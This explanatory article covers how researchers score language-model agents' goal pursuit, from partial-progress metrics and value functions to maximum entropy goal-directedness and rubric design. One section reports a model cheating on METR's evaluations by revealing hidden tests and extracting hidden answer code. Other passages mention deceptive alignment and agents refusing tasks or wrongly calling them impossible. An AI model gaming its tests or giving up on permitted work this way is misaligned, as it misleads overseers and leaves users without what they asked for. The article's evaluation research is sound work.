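# Measuring How Far a Model's Actions Serve Its Goal, and When Goal Pursuit Fails

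## Final success, partial progress and the value of an action

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web browser or a database, reads the result and picks its next call, until it stops or reaches its step limit. Researchers test agents by setting them a goal and checking whether they reached it. Goal-directedness is the usual term for how far an agent's behaviour serves a given goal, although researchers measure it in different ways. Counting successes does not show how much each action contributed to the goal, or under what conditions a model that normally pursues a goal well stops doing so.

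### What a pass/fail score discards

A run is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the last. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) represents it as a sequence of actions and observations, (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), which ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches the step limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript (the full record of a run) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight. That announcement is part of the transcript, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

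Take an agent that must book the cheapest train arriving before noon. It has to find the timetable, list the trains that arrive in time, identify the cheapest of them and book the ticket. To keep the arithmetic simple, any failure at one of these points ends the run. Under a pass/fail rule the run scores 1 if the right ticket exists at the end and 0 otherwise. The success rate over N runs is then

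success rate = (1/N) × (number of runs that achieved the goal).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula with tasks as the unit, and a graded version that averages scores between 0 and 1.

Scoring only final success gives 0 both to a train-booking agent that never finds the timetable and to one that picks the right train but fails at the payment page. Khanal and colleagues make the same point by comparing an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks with one that completes only one. Anthropic recommends partial credit for this reason. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund, which is still better than failing immediately.

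The loss grows with the length of the task. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* considers pass/fail scoring too coarse for tasks this long. It keeps full completion as its primary measure but adds a partial score, which checks each final state against about 27 checkpoints on average. The best agent at launch, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Newer results appear on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard, where Claude Opus 5 ranks first with 44.33% full completion and a partial score of 77.67%.

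The two scores can also rank agents differently. One entry for Claude Opus 5 at the "high" effort setting finished 36.89% of tasks and had a partial score of 68.92%, while an entry at the next higher setting finished 33.33% and had a partial score of 73.11%. The gap in finished tasks is about four out of 108, so it could be due to chance.

Partial scores can mislead because half a result may be worth nothing to the user. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) had agents research a subject on the live web and turn the findings into documents, spreadsheets or slides. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, fully succeeded on only 2.7% of 110 tasks but scored between 35% and 70% on three measures of partial success. One of its slide decks passed 59% of the individual checks but was too visually messy to present. A partial score is evidence of how far the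 agent got, but evaluators need to establish separately whether that progress was useful.

Pass/fail scoring also doesn't show which actions helped. If every action in a run is given the run's final score, a pointless detour in a successful booking gets full credit, and a well-chosen search in a failed booking gets none.

The reason a run stopped also matters when interpreting its result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs by agents built on nine models, over 71 "capture the flag" tasks, which are hacking exercises where the agent must find a hidden string. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up on hard tasks, and in around 30% of their messages they claimed that the task was impossible to solve with the information provided. Two agents called a tool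 on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call on every turn. All of these behaviours lower the pass rate, but little of this is good evidence that the models lacked hacking skill.

Sometimes a model scores low because the test is faulty. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After the test was repaired and the model was run with a less restrictive agent program, it scored 95%.

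### Milestones, values and advantages

A milestone is a checkable state or result on the way to the goal. The train task has four: the timetable is found, the trains are listed, the cheapest is identified, and the ticket is booked. The progress rate of a run is the share of milestones it reached, so a run that fails at the payment page scores 3/4. When some milestones matter more than others, Khanal and colleagues give each subtask a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, and add up the weights of the completed subtasks.

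A milestone should specify a result without prescribing how the agent reaches it. Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. For example, an agent that lists the trains has reached that milestone even if it found them on a different website than the designers expected.

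The progress rate measures how far the agent has come toward its goal, but not how likely it is to finish. Describing that likelihood requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act by trial and reward.

A **policy**, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. The rule may be random, so π(a | s) denotes the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For a language-model agent, the policy includes the model, its prompt and the program that connects it to its tools. The state includes whatever the agent has already read and done.

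The **value of a state** is the final score R to expect if the policy continues from there:

V(s) = E[R | s, π].

With a pass/fail score, V(s) is the chance of success from s. Suppose the train agent's chance is 0.40 at the start and 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00 after the successive milestones. Because a missed milestone ends the run with a score of 0, the value before a milestone equals the chance of reaching it times the value after it. The chance of finding the timetable is therefore 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, and the other chances are calculated the same way. The last column shows how many of 300 runs would end at each point on average.

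| Last milestone reached | Progress rate | Value | Chance of reaching the next milestone | Runs that end here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 60 |
| Timetable found | 25% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 40 |
| Trains listed | 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 50 |
| Cheapest identified | 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 30 |
| Ticket booked | 100% | 1.00 | – | 120 |

The success rate is 120/300, or 40%, and the average progress rate is 59%. Of the 180 failed runs, 60 never found a timetable and 30 failed at the booking. The success rate alone doesn't show either fault, and an engineer would fix them in different places.

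The **advantage of an action** is the value after taking it minus the value of the state before it. Write Q(s, a) for the expected final score if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

When the agent has its list of trains, picking the cheapest one raises its chance of success to 0.80, and picking any other lowers it to 0. Its policy picks the cheapest 75% of the time, so V = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.60. Picking the cheapest train therefore has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20, and picking another has an advantage of 0 − 0.60 = −0.60. Weighted by how often the agent makes each pick, the advantages must sum to zero (0.75 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0), because an advantage compares an action with what the policy does on average.

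Progress and value thus measure the same steps differently. Each milestone adds 25 points of progress, but the first two each raise the chance of success by 0.10 and the last two each raise it by 0.20. Value also depends on the agent's policy. The same state, with the same list of trains, has a higher value for an agent that never misreads a price.

An **instrumental action** is useful only because it makes a later step possible or more likely to succeed. For example, finding a timetable doesn't help a traveller who never gets a ticket. Such an action adds nothing to the final score by itself, but Q(s, a) is higher than it would be if the agent skipped the action. Some instrumental actions reach no milestone. Sorting the listed trains by price leaves the progress rate at 50%, but it may raise the chance of success from 0.60 to, say, 0.66. Only a measure based on value would show this gain.

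### The 2024 goal-directedness project

An early attempt to evaluate language models along these lines came out of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in the summer of 2024. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* described the first four weeks of work. They defined goal-directedness as a model's ability to steer the world towards a particular outcome, and split it into the intention to fulfil a goal and competence at fulfilling it. They emphasised competence because a model that cannot pursue goals competently is less dangerous, whatever it intends. Their main worry was deceptive alignment, in which a model hides a goal of its own until after deployment. In a later comment on the report, Donoway wrote more exactly that they aimed to determine how useful a model's actions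 are for fulfilling the goal, under what conditions models fail, how far ahead they can act and plan, and how they behave under adverse circumstances or conflicting goals.

The team built two simulated environments and tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o in them. Both models are now outdated, so the study is useful today for its test design rather than as a guide to what current agents can do.

In the negotiation environment, the model was a buyer with a budget and a list of items, and GPT-3.5 Turbo played the seller. The buyer's goal was to gain as much value as possible by paying less than the items were worth. Ten tasks varied the conditions, including too small a budget, illegal goods, items that nobody can buy (such as the solar system), and irrelevant or absurd descriptions. GPT-4o generally did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, especially when the descriptions contained noise. As the buyer, GPT-3.5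 Turbo often offered more than its budget allowed, which raised its nominal gains but broke the rules of the task. GPT-4o kept to the budget but tended not to buy illegal items, so it gained less on that task.

Both models failed a task whose instructions stated that the seller would accept only offers above the asking price, and that such offers would lose value. Neither model worked out that the best response was to keep bidding low or to walk away without an offer.

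In the business environment, the model had a budget and chose among decisions with known or probabilistic profits over several time steps. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn compared the models with a baseline that picked a random subset of the available decisions at each step. GPT-3.5 Turbo did significantly better than the baseline, and GPT-4o did significantly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o did poorly on two of the twelve tasks, one where the most profitable choices went against company values and one where they were illegal but would bring the company no repercussions. Arike and colleagues suspected that its harmlessness training was the cause. Low scores on these two tasks therefore probably reflect a competing goal rather than an inability to find the profitable option.

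The random baseline also showed that a model with hardly any goal-directedness would score about 0.5, not 0. A model can score 0 only by seeking out the worst decisions, which also takes goal-directed effort.

The team wrote a second version of five of the twelve business tasks. In the original versions, a model could earn the maximum by taking the best profit at each step, but in the second versions it had to keep its options open for later quarters. This added requirement cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance significantly, while GPT-4o's changed noticeably on only two of the five tasks. In one task, a decision that cost more than 4,000 dollars would restrict the model to small, low-profit decisions for the next five quarters. The models' written reasoning shows that GPT-4o avoided such decisions to stay flexible, while GPT-3.5 Turbo misread the warning as an instruction and concluded that it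 had to start with such a decision.

More ordinary failings explained much of the remaining gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged more than five faulty tool calls or budget violations per run, compared with less than one for GPT-4o, and it was worse at arithmetic. Models that had to act without writing out their reasoning always did worst. GPT-4o already scored very high on most of the tasks, which left little room to measure stronger models.

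A commenter on the report objected that the environments looked like a general capability test, which gives a model a goal and measures how well the model pursues it. The commenter questioned whether this would add much to existing agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software, and wanted narrower questions more relevant to safety, such as whether models have goals that nobody gave them in a prompt and what they do when goals conflict.

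One author answered that the added value would come from splitting goal-directedness into separate abilities, such as instrumental reasoning, coherence and coping with unfamiliar environments, and scoring each across generations of models. The author admitted that the report should have made this plan clearer. Donoway replied that such a test differs from one of general reasoning because it measures how useful actions are and when goal pursuit fails, and that the team was still building the long tasks it needed for this. She also acknowledged that the approach assumes that a model that competently pursues its own goals should also competently pursue goals from a prompt. She wrote that it would be a major limitation if this assumption were wrong.

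The objection mostly holds for the results published at that point. The team chose environments in which a single final number summarises the outcome, and a model that overspends and miscalculates will do badly on almost any test. The paired business tasks are the exception, because they change one requirement and show how much worse the model does as a result. Even these tasks do not establish whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was unable to plan ahead or just didn't. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) made that distinction central by examining how far models use the capabilities they have. The 2024 team turned to the conditions of failure in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues), which studied how agents depart from an assigned goal over long periods of operation.

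## Choosing the goal, the success rule and the behaviour to compare with

Before scoring goal pursuit, evaluators must choose whose goal to score, what counts as reaching it, and which behaviours should get zero and full marks. Any of these choices can change the result a great deal, even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

### Whose goal

Evaluators usually score the goal in the prompt, such as booking the cheapest train that arrives before noon. They can instead infer a goal from behaviour, by watching many bookings and finding the goal that best predicts them. If the agent keeps picking the train at the top of the list, "book the first train listed" predicts its choices better than "book the cheapest train". Such an agent behaves very consistently but does badly on the user's goal.

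Researchers who score an agent only against the goal in its prompt can miss other influences on its actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole map in view. In some grids a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

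In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its share of optimal moves did not reveal this preference, because both routes were optimal. The share was 76.0%, compared with 74.3% in the same grids without a key. The success rate fell from 75.5% without the key to 71.4% with it, but with about 100 runs in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

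### What counts as success

A success rule has to specify which ways of reaching the goal are allowed. For example, an agent that writes a reservation directly into the test's database would pass an automatic check of that database without having booked a train.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June that depends almost entirely on the success rule. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent program. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information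 about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

All three estimates come from the same runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The estimate of over 270 hours is more than twenty times as high and far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model is not significantly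 beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheats can bias the estimate of its honest ability. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five attempts in which it cheats. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 2/5 = 40% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The 40% is a fair estimate of the model's honest ability only if the model would have done equally well on the discarded attempts without cheating. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the estimate is too high. In METR's case, discarding runs also left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

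The right rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting cheating as failure measures whether users get what they asked for, within the limits they set, but it can underestimate ability because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model obtains a passing mark, which is a different goal from the one in the prompt. Under every rule, a cheating run that nobody detects counts as a success.

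METR also believes that the agent program's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators should publish both with the score. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What marks zero and what marks full marks

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what a very bad and a very good agent would get. Evaluators therefore often convert it:

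normalised score = (agent's score − baseline score) / (reference score − baseline score).

The baseline policy is the behaviour that scores 0%, and the reference policy is the behaviour that scores 100%. An agent gets a negative score if it does worse than the baseline, and a score above 100% if it does better than the reference.

A task from Everitt and colleagues is simple enough for us to calculate the effect of each choice. The agent receives blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, can take noisy measurements of them, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. With three blocks, a randomly chosen pair is 15.00 cm tall on average, while the tallest pair averages 16.25 cm. Suppose the agent's towers average 15.80 cm but would average 16.00 cm if it made full use of its measuring ability, and a human expert's towers average 16.10 cm.

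| Zero | Full marks | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| No tower (0 cm) | Best possible play (16.25 cm) | 97% |
| Random pair (15.00 cm) | Best possible play (16.25 cm) | 64% |
| Random pair (15.00 cm) | Human expert (16.10 cm) | 73% |
| Random pair (15.00 cm) | The model's own best (16.00 cm) | 80% |

The 97% is misleading because a random pair of blocks would score 92% on that scale. Subtracting the random baseline corrects for this, but it also magnifies small differences, since the whole scale now covers only 1.25 cm and each millimetre changes the score by 8 percentage points. The closer random play comes to the reference, the more runs an evaluator needs for a stable score.

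"Random play" also needs a definition. A model that typed random commands might never build a tower. Everitt and colleagues calculated their baseline from a random pair of blocks, so zero on their scale represents an agent that builds a complete tower but chooses its blocks at random.

Random play cannot serve as the only reference point. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a widely used set of Atari games for testing agents, describes what happens when researchers divide each score by the random agent's score. In Freeway, where random play scores close to zero, learning agents that scored 10 to 20 points had normalised scores in the thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent had a normalised score above 1. These numbers reflect how badly random play does in each game more than how well the agents play.

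Atari researchers now commonly use a human player as the reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains the resulting scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is human-level play. For Pong, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a random score of −20.7 and a human score of 14.6. An agent that ties with its opponent has a game score of 0, which is 20.7/35.3, or about 0.59, on this scale.

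The weakness of this scale is that humans differ greatly. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) placed human world records on the usual scale and found a median of 4,400%. Rainbow, a well-known learning agent, had a median of 200%. That is above the usual human reference, but in a game where the record is 4,400%, an agent at 200% would score only 4.5% if the record counted as 100%. Researchers also disagree about how good the usual human reference is. The 2019 paper calls it a beginner baseline and the 2026 paper attributes it to professional players, though both take it from the same work by Mnih and colleagues.

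Best possible play avoids this problem, but evaluators can calculate it only in environments simple enough to solve. Arghal and colleagues calculated it for their grids with a standard search algorithm. The agent's moves were optimal 100% of the time in grids without obstacles and 66.6% of the time in mazes with a single route to the goal. A random choice among the four moves would be optimal 25% of the time in such a maze, so the normalised score is (66.6 − 25)/75 = 55%.

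But a shortfall from best possible play can have several causes. The agent may have misread the map and then acted sensibly on that misreading. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from misreading the map rather than from pursuing the goal weakly. The exact share is uncertain, because the classifier identified only about 70% of the squares correctly and some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance.

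Comparing a model with its own best performance is meant to take ability out of the score. Everitt and colleagues object to measures that equate goal-directedness with task performance, and they estimate each model's best from how well it does on the separate parts of a task. A weak model can therefore score 100% by using all its ability, and a score clearly above 100% means the evaluator underestimated that ability.

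### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

All these scores measure how well an agent performs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how well a goal predicts what the agent does. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the goal predicts behaviour than a blind guess does.

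In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The hypothesis is that the mouse wants cheese, so the utility U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The calculation starts with a family of behaviours that the goal could explain. A mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes, so the family has to cover every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that a mouse could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids any assumptions beyond the goal itself. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

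π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

Such policies are called soft-optimal. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 the policy picks actions at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. If β is negative, it favours worse actions. For the mouse, the formula gives a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−2β)) of moving towards the cheese.

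The next step is to find the member of the family that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour. A prediction's accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 · ln p + 0.2 · ln(1 − p).

| β | Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Accuracy (nats) | Gain over a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.56 | 0.14 |
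| 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1.50 | 0.95 | −0.65 | 0.04 |

The policy in this family that best predicts the mouse has β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and moves towards the cheese exactly as often as the mouse does. A more rational policy predicts the mouse less well because it gives too little probability to the mouse's mistakes.

The last step subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess, which is ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable at infinite β, so its accuracy is 0 and its MEG is 0.69 nats.

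For a policy π that makes several decisions D, the definition adds up the gains:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π_β(D | what the agent observes) − ln(1/number of options) ) ].

In longer tasks, an algorithm computes the soft-optimal policies by working backwards from the last decision. It then raises β if the real agent gets more utility than the soft-optimal policy, and lowers β if it gets less. The algorithm requires running different policies in the environment, so an evaluator cannot compute MEG from a log of past behaviour alone. MacDermott and colleagues tested it only in a small grid world and warn that it may be computationally intractable in larger settings.

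MEG differs noticeably from a normalised success rate. If random movement scores 0% and a perfect mouse scores 100%, a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time scores (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 60%. Its MEG is only 28% of the perfect mouse's, because occasional mistakes make behaviour much harder to predict.

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of the measure:

- **Invariance.** Multiplying the utility by any number other than zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. If the cheese is worth twice as much, the best β is simply half as large.
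- **Bounds.** MEG is never negative, and it is 0 for an agent that acts uniformly at random. Its upper limit is the sum of ln(number of options) over all decisions. An agent reaches it if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one.
- **No goal without influence.** If an agent's decisions cannot affect the utility, its MEG is 0.

MEG's upper limit grows with the size of the task. It is 0.69 nats for one left-or-right decision and 6.9 nats for ten. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and a longer task gives an agent more opportunities to provide that evidence. Scores from tasks of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

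A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position, with β at minus infinity. The same score follows from invariance, since multiplying the utility by −1 turns a cheese-seeker into a cheese-avoider without changing MEG. MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident, and never getting any is clearly not an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that evaluators can tell the two mice apart by giving MEG a minus sign whenever the agent does worse than random. This signed version is better for testing whether an agent serves a user's goal.

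### Whether goal-directedness has an objective measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Much of its argument consists of variations on the mouse example, used as objections to MEG.

One group of variations concerns goals the agent cannot influence. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as optimal cheese-seeking. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG scores such an agent 0, by the third property above. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues likewise write that a lack of evidence does not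 necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The objection is a good reason not to read 0 as "no goal", but it doesn't show that MEG attributes goals too readily.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. The proof of the third property also covers this case, because it uses only the fact that all policies have the same expected utility. The most random way to attain that utility is to act uniformly at random, so the family has a single member and MEG is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest instead that the result now depends on how one formalises the situation, because the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But the score could be positive only if the utility also depended on something the mouse can influence, such as how long it survives, and that would be a different goal.

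Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want cheese, cheddar, or anything that stops its hunger. If cheddar is the only food it ever finds, all three goals predict the same movements and have the same MEG.

In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, for example, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they widened the goal area from one square to three, the MEG of the optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8 (with four squares it was 18.9). A larger area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When an algorithm instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, MEG stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the search favoured a goal consisting only of those squares, which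 predicted the behaviour better than the real goal did.

They also proved that MEG cannot be higher for a distant goal than for a nearer one through which all of the agent's influence passes. For example, if a booking agent can affect a traveller's arrival only through the ticket, its MEG will be at least as high for the ticket as for the arrival. At the extreme, every deterministic agent is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so an evaluator would learn little about a language model from MEG if the goal were defined over the text it writes. This problem is much smaller for a goal stated in a prompt, because the evaluator can write down in advance which outcomes count.

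Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each of which bases its decision on the other's. MEG needs a causal model without loops, but here each decision is a cause of the other. Game-theoretic methods can handle such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An evaluator can avoid the loop by letting the mice move in turn and treating one of them as a fixed part of the environment. MEG is then well defined for the other mouse, but the score holds only against that opponent. It may change if the opponent learns to bluff, which is a real limitation when evaluating agents that negotiate or compete.

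Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can read goals from a model's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task each had learned. This result is weak evidence against other methods. Arghal and colleagues used activations instead of weights and usually recovered the approximate position of the goal square. But they already knew the goal from the prompt, so they did not show that the method can uncover a goal that nobody specified.

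Rajcic and Søgaard's broader claim is that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the model researchers use to describe it. This is true of MEG, which depends on the chosen goal, variables and environment, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. But the result isn't a matter of opinion, because two evaluators who make the same choices and compute MEG for the same known goal will get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard don't consider such measures fundamentally misguided. They reasonably ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and to use the measures only in suitable settings. Their argument does rule out a single goal-directedness score that belongs to an agent regardless of goal and environment.

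### Limits on inferring goals from behaviour

Even a goal that explains all of an agent's observed behaviour may not predict what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can conclude about an agent from its behaviour. They assume that the agent picks the action it expects to be best according to its internal world model, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed. These assumptions are generous, since real agents also make mistakes.

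Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and tries to maximise the share of patients who recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The observer knows how patients with each blood pressure level respond to each treatment, and now wants to predict what the AI will do for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues constructed two internal models that fit all the observations equally well:

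| | Recovery in the observed patients | Recovery with fixed blood pressure, model 1 | Recovery with fixed blood pressure, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model 1 and an AI with model 2 have the same goal, and both chose treatment 1 before. For the new patients, the first will choose treatment 1 and the second will choose treatment 0. No amount of further data on the original patients would reveal which model an AI has, because an unobserved factor influences both blood pressure and recovery.

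Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a known change of this kind. The observer is more likely to be able to do so if the new condition was already common in the observed data. In the example, the observations imply only that the AI's expected advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between −0.4 and +0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If the observer and the AI know that something has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any action.

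The range widens when the observer is also unsure of the goal. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure indicates health. The advantage of treatment 1 could then be as low as −0.64. With no known link between the two notions, it could be as low as −1, the worst possible value, and the observations would be useless for prediction.

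Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range, provided the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in each one. To learn how the medical AI will treat patients on the second drug, evaluators should therefore test it on cases with controlled blood pressure, because a larger sample of the original patients would not answer the question.

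## Scoring partial progress with milestones and rubrics

Once evaluators have chosen the goal, the success rule and the scale, they can measure how far a failed run got by checking which milestones it reached. Many use a rubric, a written list of requirements, often with points attached. A rubric can cover the quality of a result as well as milestones, such as whether a report supports its claims.

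### Writing the milestones

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company. Programs check most milestones by looking at files, the company's internal websites and the record of the agent's actions. In a task to set up a database server, the agent earns one point for downloading the code, three for building the program and two for getting the server to run. Building earns the most because the agent has to change the build settings first.

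Each milestone should be specific enough that two people would agree whether a run reached it. For the train task, "finds a suitable train" is too vague, while "names the cheapest train that arrives before noon" has a definite answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected rubrics from existing agent benchmarks and removed about 6% of items as ambiguous or unverifiable. For example, nobody can verify a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information unless the rubric specifies a source or date. They also removed items that combined several independent conditions.

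Weights are harder to get right. Suppose agent A always lists the trains but never gets further, while agent B fails to find the timetable in 55% of its runs and books the right ticket in the other 45%. With four equally weighted milestones, A's average progress rate is 50% and B's is 45%, so the agent that never books a ticket ranks first. If the milestones instead count for 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, A scores 20% and B still scores 45%. Evaluators could also base the weights on how much each milestone raises the chance of success, but they would first have to estimate those chances.

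*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how generous partial credit can hide large differences in task completion. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4 completed 39.0% of the tasks and the open model Lemur-70b completed 11.6%, but their progress rates were 76.5% and 71.8%. Progress in this task depends on how closely the agent's result matches the request, so a roughly suitable product probably earned most of the credit.

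Many tasks also have more than one solution. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each one has a single sequence of subgoals. Agents can still take detours, but the test no longer covers the choice between solutions. *OSWorld 2.0* allows different solutions by comparing the final state of the computer with all checkpoints, in no fixed order. This works only for milestones whose effects are visible in the final state. Reading a timetable changes nothing in the railway's database, so evaluators would have to check the transcript for that milestone.

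In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) took the milestones for their hacking puzzles from public solution guides. A guide may describe only one of several solutions, so they recommend a separate list of milestones for each solution. A run can then get its score from the list it fits best. As another safeguard, Xu and colleagues give full credit for a correct final result if a checker misjudged an intermediate step. Without such a rule, a train agent that went straight to the cheapest suitable train could lose a quarter of its score for never listing the others.

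Evaluators must also decide whether a run can lose progress. Suppose the train agent books the right ticket and then accidentally cancels it while choosing a seat. The agent reached every milestone at some point, but the traveller has no ticket. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, warns that a grader can overcount partial progress if it counts a requirement as met whenever any screenshot shows evidence of it. Evaluators should use the final state to score results the user needs at the end, but they can credit information the agent only had to find along the way once the agent has found it.

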